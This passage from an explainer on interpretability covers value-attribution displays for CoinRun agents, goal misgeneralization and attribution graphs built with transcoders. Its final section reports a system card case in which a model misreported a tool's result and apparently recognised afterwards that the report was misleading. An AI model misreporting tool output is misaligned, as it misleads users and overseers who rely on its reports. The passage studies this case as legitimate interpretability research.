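The team's best guess is that the network learned from things that nearly always occur together, such as neighbouring pixels, or the coin and the long wall at the end of every level. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the right total in every training level, so training does little to favour one over the other.

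If the network has learned 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall, a negative score for the wall is correct, because hiding the wall would raise the value by 1 point. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network treats reaching the wall as a bad outcome. Preventing this mistake requires showing the network a coin without a wall, or a wall without a coin, because a better approximation can't prevent it.

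Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) had the same difficulty in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with CoinRun agents they trained themselves. When they used the gradient of the value with respect to pixels, buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value. They therefore ignored the signs and looked only at the size of the scores. This avoids some false conclusions, but it loses the distinction between what raises the value and what lowers it, which was one of the main attractions of the 2020 display.

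The scores were also hard to interpret in unusual images. In the image with the false buzzsaw, most features had both large positive and large negative scores. The team had no good explanation for this mixture of signs. Images like this one also often had a large remainder outside the NMF directions, possibly because every image counts equally in the NMF, so a few extreme images have little influence on the directions.

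The display shows the remainder as an extra feature. This matters most when someone is investigating an error, because errors tend to occur in unusual images, where the named features explain the least. A large remainder is a good reason to test the explanation before relying on it.

### When the coin moves

The display gave positive scores to coins, but later experiments showed that the agent was not trying to reach them. In ordinary CoinRun the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent can succeed just by going to the end.

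Langosco and colleagues trained agents on ordinary levels and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. A separate study, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), replicated this. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) found that the published agent from the 2020 display showed the same behavior.

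They also applied the display's tools to levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer had a positive score, and no feature clearly detected coins, though several responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. This suggests that the earlier coin feature depended partly on the coin's location and surroundings, which would fit the false coin's appearance beside a wall, where real coins also appear.

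One of the display's builders commented on the post and gave several reasons for caution. The modified levels came from a slightly different version of the game, without the squares that show the agent's speed. jbkjr and Langosco had also used the modified levels to choose the features, so they might have missed a coin feature with a weaker effect. Icons show only the strongest examples, so coins can appear in most of a feature's examples even if they have little effect on it. In the 2020 display, for example, one feature's examples all contained buzzsaws, although the feature often responded to platforms without any.

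Langosco and colleagues got a clearer answer by measuring the value directly. They compared its average across 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The average was much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

They then replaced the wall at the end with one the agent could walk through. The value was highest just before the wall, so an agent following it would have stopped there. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through. The value and the actions therefore depended on different cues, even though the two outputs share most of a network. A display that explains the value perfectly may still be wrong about why the agent acts as it does, so an explanation of an action should use that action's logit as the target.

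The problem was fairly easy to reduce. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it.

### Whether other agents have such clear features

The 2020 team suspected that it could find clear features only because the game generates so many different levels. To test this, it trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged whether each agent's features made sense. On average, they found about 20% of the features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels and 84% in those trained on 100,000. The share of new levels that the agents completed also rose, from about 63% to 99%.

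The judgments were subjective, and the researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. They also stopped once the trend seemed clear. The team considers the idea highly unproven, which seems right. Still, the pattern is a warning that a similar display may be much less useful for an agent with narrow training.

Single channels were also a good choice in another game-playing network. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studied an agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle game. Individual channels already contained all the interpretable features that a sparse autoencoder found. They also detected the agent's planned actions more accurately than the autoencoder's features did, by an average of 5.9% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

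*how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, describes a maze-playing agent with nearly the same design as the CoinRun network. The agent has to collect coloured keys in a fixed order and then a gem. Unlike the CoinRun network, it had no separate channels for the different objects in its later convolutional layers. The same channels responded to all of them, at different levels of activation, and sparse autoencoders didn't separate the objects either. A display that gives each object its own colour would be misleading for this agent.

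Its activations could also be negative, and strongly negative ones marked the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit. They rose to nearly zero once the agent had collected the object there. When the researcher set the activations in three arms of a maze to zero, the agent went to the remaining arm every time. Zero was therefore not a neutral reference value for this network. Setting a unit to zero removed information about an object and also produced the pattern that normally appears after the agent has collected it.

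## Attribution graphs for language models

Language models combine two difficulties described earlier. Many of their units respond to several unrelated things, and many nonlinear steps separate a unit from the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deal with both by changing the network instead of correcting the estimate. For one prompt at a time, they build a substitute in which activation times gradient gives the exact effect of one internal feature on the next. They draw the results as an *attribution graph*, a diagram of features and their linear effects on one another and on the output. (Summit's diagrams have the same name but don't measure effects on a logit.)

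### Replacing the nonlinear parts

In a language model, attention layers alternate with layers of neurons, called *MLPs* (multilayer perceptrons), which process each word's position separately. Both kinds of layer add their output to the residual stream.

Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with a *transcoder*, a network trained to produce an MLP's output from its input using only a few features at a time. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which describes the activations at one point in a model, a transcoder approximates a step of the computation. Replacing the MLP this way removes its nonlinearity from the path between features. In their *cross-layer* version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later layer.

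They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. The research model's largest transcoder had about 88 features active at each word and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. For Haiku, about 235 features were active and the error was 21.7%. Training a transcoder takes far more computation than a backward pass. They estimate about 3,800 hours on a high-end graphics processor for Gemma 2 9B, an open model, but the same transcoder can then be used for any number of prompts.

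If you simply swap the transcoder in and run the research model, the most likely next word matches the original's on about 50% of test prompts. (The test used only words that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it excluded the easiest cases.) This is too inaccurate for explaining individual outputs, so for each prompt they make three further changes:

1. They hold every attention weight at the value it had on this prompt.
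2. They also fix the number by which the model rescales the residual stream before each layer.
3. At each layer and position, they add the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's imitation. These constants are the *error terms*.

The result, a *local replacement model*, has exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement to a Taylor approximation, because the two models may respond differently once the activations change.

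### An example with two features

The research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". To use invented numbers, suppose a "digital" feature has an activation of 4 at the word "Digital", and we want its effect on a "say D" feature at the end of the prompt.

An attention head at the end of the prompt gives the word "Digital" a weight of 0.5. After passing through the head, each unit of the "digital" feature's activation has a dot product of 3 with the direction that "say D" reads. Normalization divides the result by 2. The fixed weight between the two features is therefore 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75, and the effect is

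4 × 0.75 = 3.

This score is activation times gradient with a reference value of zero. The target is the input to the "say D" feature before its nonlinearity. If other features contribute 2 and error terms contribute −0.5, the total input is 4.5. Removing the "digital" feature lowers the total by 3, to 1.5, exactly matching its score.

The attribution is exact for only one step. Transcoder features use a nonlinearity called JumpReLU, which passes on an input above a threshold and outputs zero below it. If the threshold for "say D" is 2, its activation is 4.5 with the "digital" feature and 0 without it. Suppose "say D" adds 0.4 times its activation to the "DAG" logit. Multiplying along the path gives a predicted drop in the logit of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 when "digital" is removed, but the actual drop through "say D" is 4.5 × 0.4 = 1.8. Saturation and redundancy can therefore still cause problems on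 longer paths.

### Drawing and pruning the graph

The graph has a node for each active feature at each position, each word of the prompt, each error term and each likely output. An edge is the direct effect of one node on another, and effects that pass through other features appear as paths. Clicking on a feature shows passages that activate it and the words it makes more likely.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, the software takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1. In the example, inputs of 3, 2 and −0.5 become shares of 55%, 36% and 9%. The software then multiplies the shares along every path from a node to the output and adds up the results. If "say D" supplies 40% of the logit's input, the "digital" feature's influence through "say D" is 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22. By default, the software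 keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph.

Taking absolute values prevents opposing effects from cancelling out. But it also makes a feature with one helpful path and one equally harmful path look influential, even if removing the feature would change nothing.

Pruning typically leaves a tenth as many nodes and about one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues measure the loss with a *completeness score*, the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features and words instead of error terms or deleted nodes. They give these figures for another acronym:

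| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A stricter measure, the *replacement score*, is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's words without meeting an error term. The research model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". In unpruned graphs for this prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder, so 39% of the influence started at error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the score was 0.37. The completeness scores were nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.78.

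People then group the remaining features by hand. For example, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but on this prompt they all matter only because the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering and found no method that covered all their cases. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes an automated method that reduces the manual work. Grouping makes the diagrams much easier to read, but it also lets the researcher's expectations influence the interpretation.

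### Testing a graph on the original model

Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by changing groups of features in the original model. They usually reverse the sign of a group's activations, because setting them to zero often has too little effect on the output.

One test used Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. The graph had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. This result fits the graph's two paths, but suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6.

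These interventions are a less demanding test than they may appear. The researchers kept attention frozen, chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and sometimes intervened strongly (one group of features needed five times its original activation, with the sign reversed). A direct edge is almost certain to pass because the intervention uses the same frozen weights as the graph. The interventions are informative mainly about whether the predicted effects continue through later features.

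Two broader checks give a better idea of the graphs' accuracy. On 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in the graph and measured the change in later features. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. The researchers also disturbed the research model and its local replacement in the same way and compared the responses. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), with a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. I therefore trust the graph's ranking of nearby effects much more than its estimate of how a disturbance spreads through the whole model.

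### What moved out of sight

Freezing attention makes the effects linear but leaves out why a head attended to one word over another. In the invented example, halving the "digital" feature's activation lowers its contribution to "say D" from 3 to 1.5 in the local replacement model. If the feature also helps attract the head's attention, the attention weight in the real model might drop from 0.5 to 0.25, which would make the contribution 2 × 0.25 × 3 / 2 = 0.75.

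Sometimes an attribution graph leaves out the whole explanation for an answer. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a passage about visiting Aunt Sally that ended with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph traced the answer "Sally" to the earlier word "Sally", but didn't show why the model had attended to that word. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B, but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

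The standard graph also omits inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that stay off when it recognises a name, and explaining why it invents an answer may require knowing what suppressed them. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". As with silent units, the most practical remedy is to compare against a second input.

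Error terms have edges going out but none coming in, so a path traced back through the model stops when it reaches one. They were particularly common in a prompt that used scrambled spelling to ask for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse.

The transcoder may also produce the right output through different steps than the model uses. For an analogy about Copenhagen, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but if the model strengthens the idea of Copenhagen step by step, the graph misrepresents how the model works. The feature directions also overlap, so the share of the attribution each feature receives depends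 on which other features the transcoder learned.

### Bringing attention back

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an explanation of where attention goes. A head's score for an earlier word is the product of a query and a key, so if we write the activations at both positions as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

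activation of the query feature × activation of the key feature × a fixed weight.

A pair with activations of 2 and 3 and a weight of 0.5 adds 3 to the score. The pairs, together with terms for biases and errors, add up to the whole score. Softmax then compares the scores of all the words, so a full explanation also has to cover why other words scored lower. Kamath and colleagues can calculate those scores but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

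They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge. This was impractical with transcoders because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They therefore use sparse autoencoders at every layer and connect only adjacent layers. However, this reintroduces the MLPs' nonlinearity, so effects through MLPs are again local linear estimates.

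For the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads combined a general search for names with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys of selected heads (about 3–10% of the total), Claude 3.5 Haiku began to suggest generic aunts' names instead of "Sally". They needed fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention of the others, probably because the other heads otherwise compensated, as McGrath and colleagues had found for whole layers.

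Another approach is to simplify the attention itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (December 2025) describes a version of GPT-2 trained further to use fewer attention connections. Accounting for 90% of the attribution between features took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs than in the original model. The explanation applies to the retrained model, so it is less helpful to people who use the original.

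Progress on the error terms has been slower. In November 2026, *Cross-Layer TopK* reported a design that divides a fixed number of active features among layers. On 100 prompts, this design had the best scores of four, but its replacement score was only 0.04 higher than that of per-layer transcoders with the same number of active features, and its completeness score was only 0.008 higher.

### Tracing neurons instead of learned features

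All this assumes that a language model's own neurons are a poor basis for explanations. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged that assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They applied RelP, the modified backward pass described earlier, directly to the neurons inside each MLP, so they needed no transcoder or error terms.

The method scores a neuron by multiplying its activation, or the difference between its activations on two prompts, by a modified gradient. It changes only the backward pass, where it treats attention weights and normalization factors as constants. The neurons' activation function multiplies an input x by a factor σ(x) between 0 and 1, and the method treats that factor as a constant too. Where the model multiplies two signals, the method halves the gradient to each.

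The halving matters because each neuron's activation in these models is a product. Suppose a neuron's two inputs are 2 and 3. The factor σ(2) is 0.88, so the activation is 2 × 0.88 × 3 = 5.28. Without the halving, each input would score 5.28, and the total would be twice the activation. Halving reduces each score to 2.64, so the two scores add up to the activation. They don't predict what would happen if one input were removed.

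The main benchmark tests whether Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". The target is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other. For each of four sentence types, Arora and colleagues scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the highest-scoring ones on 40 more. They set all the other neurons to their average activations and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb remained. They also set only the selected neurons to their averages, to see whether any preference remained without them.

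About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. RelP, with one backward pass, did better than integrated gradients with ten. With RelP, circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had usually used the MLP's output, which mixes neurons together, and circuits built from it were about 100 times larger. To test connections, the researchers started with the top 1,000 neurons and kept about 100,000 edges, which preserved over 80% of the preference.

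The researchers also traced how a version of Llama trained for chat names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

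These results strongly support including neurons as a baseline. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons much worse than transcoders, but had selected neurons by activation rather than contribution. The evidence against learned features is weaker because the benchmark covers simple grammar and compares neurons with sparse autoencoders, not cross-layer transcoders. A small circuit also isn't necessarily readable, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their method also freezes attention, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to a particular word.

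In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features read and write in nearly the same directions as a single neuron. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, such features accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations, with the highest share in the largest model. The other features varied more between training runs, which is a reason to be cautious about treating them as parts of the original model.

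Transcoders still had advantages over neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for detectors of specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never did. Neurons were also harder to interpret at moderate activations than at their strongest. Neurons therefore seem a sensible first choice for late layers, and transcoders seem more useful for early layers and very specific concepts.

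### Public graph viewers

Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing* announced a public version of the method on 29 May 2025. The release consists of a software library called circuit-tracer and a viewer on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models. Users can generate a graph from a prompt on the website or run the library on their own computers. Neuronpedia later added steering, which lets users change a feature's activation and see the effect on the output.

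*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 21 April 2026) announced graphs that include attention, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. The graphs are available for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Triangles represent attention features and circles represent transcoder features. Selecting a triangle lists the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to where that attention feature attended.

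The viewer was still available in late November 2026, when Neuronpedia had just added pages for 8.6 million individual neurons from nine models. The library has practical limits, even on open models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which used the library to study whether models plan ahead, traced only the 7,500 most influential features per graph, partly because larger graphs were hard to fit in memory.

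### A graph for a production model

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes using attribution graphs to investigate the model before its release. Automated tests had found that the model sometimes misreported a software tool's output. In one case, the tool returned 492 for a mathematics problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the investigators wanted to know whether the model was trying to deceive the user.

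One path in the graph carried an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. A competing path carried an "ends in 91" feature from the question, where the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The second path had more influence on the output. Anthropic concluded that the model had drawn on its earlier calculation and that the substitution was probably not intentional deception.

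This explanation is plausible, and a list of active features would not have provided it. But the explanation covers only how the model arrived at the number. After the model wrote 491, features for deception and mistakes became active, and a separate tool that describes activations in words also associated the answer with deception. Anthropic therefore thinks the model recognised afterwards that its report was misleading. Suppressing the "ends in 91" feature and checking whether the model then reports 492 would test the graph directly, but Anthropic describes no such experiment for this case.
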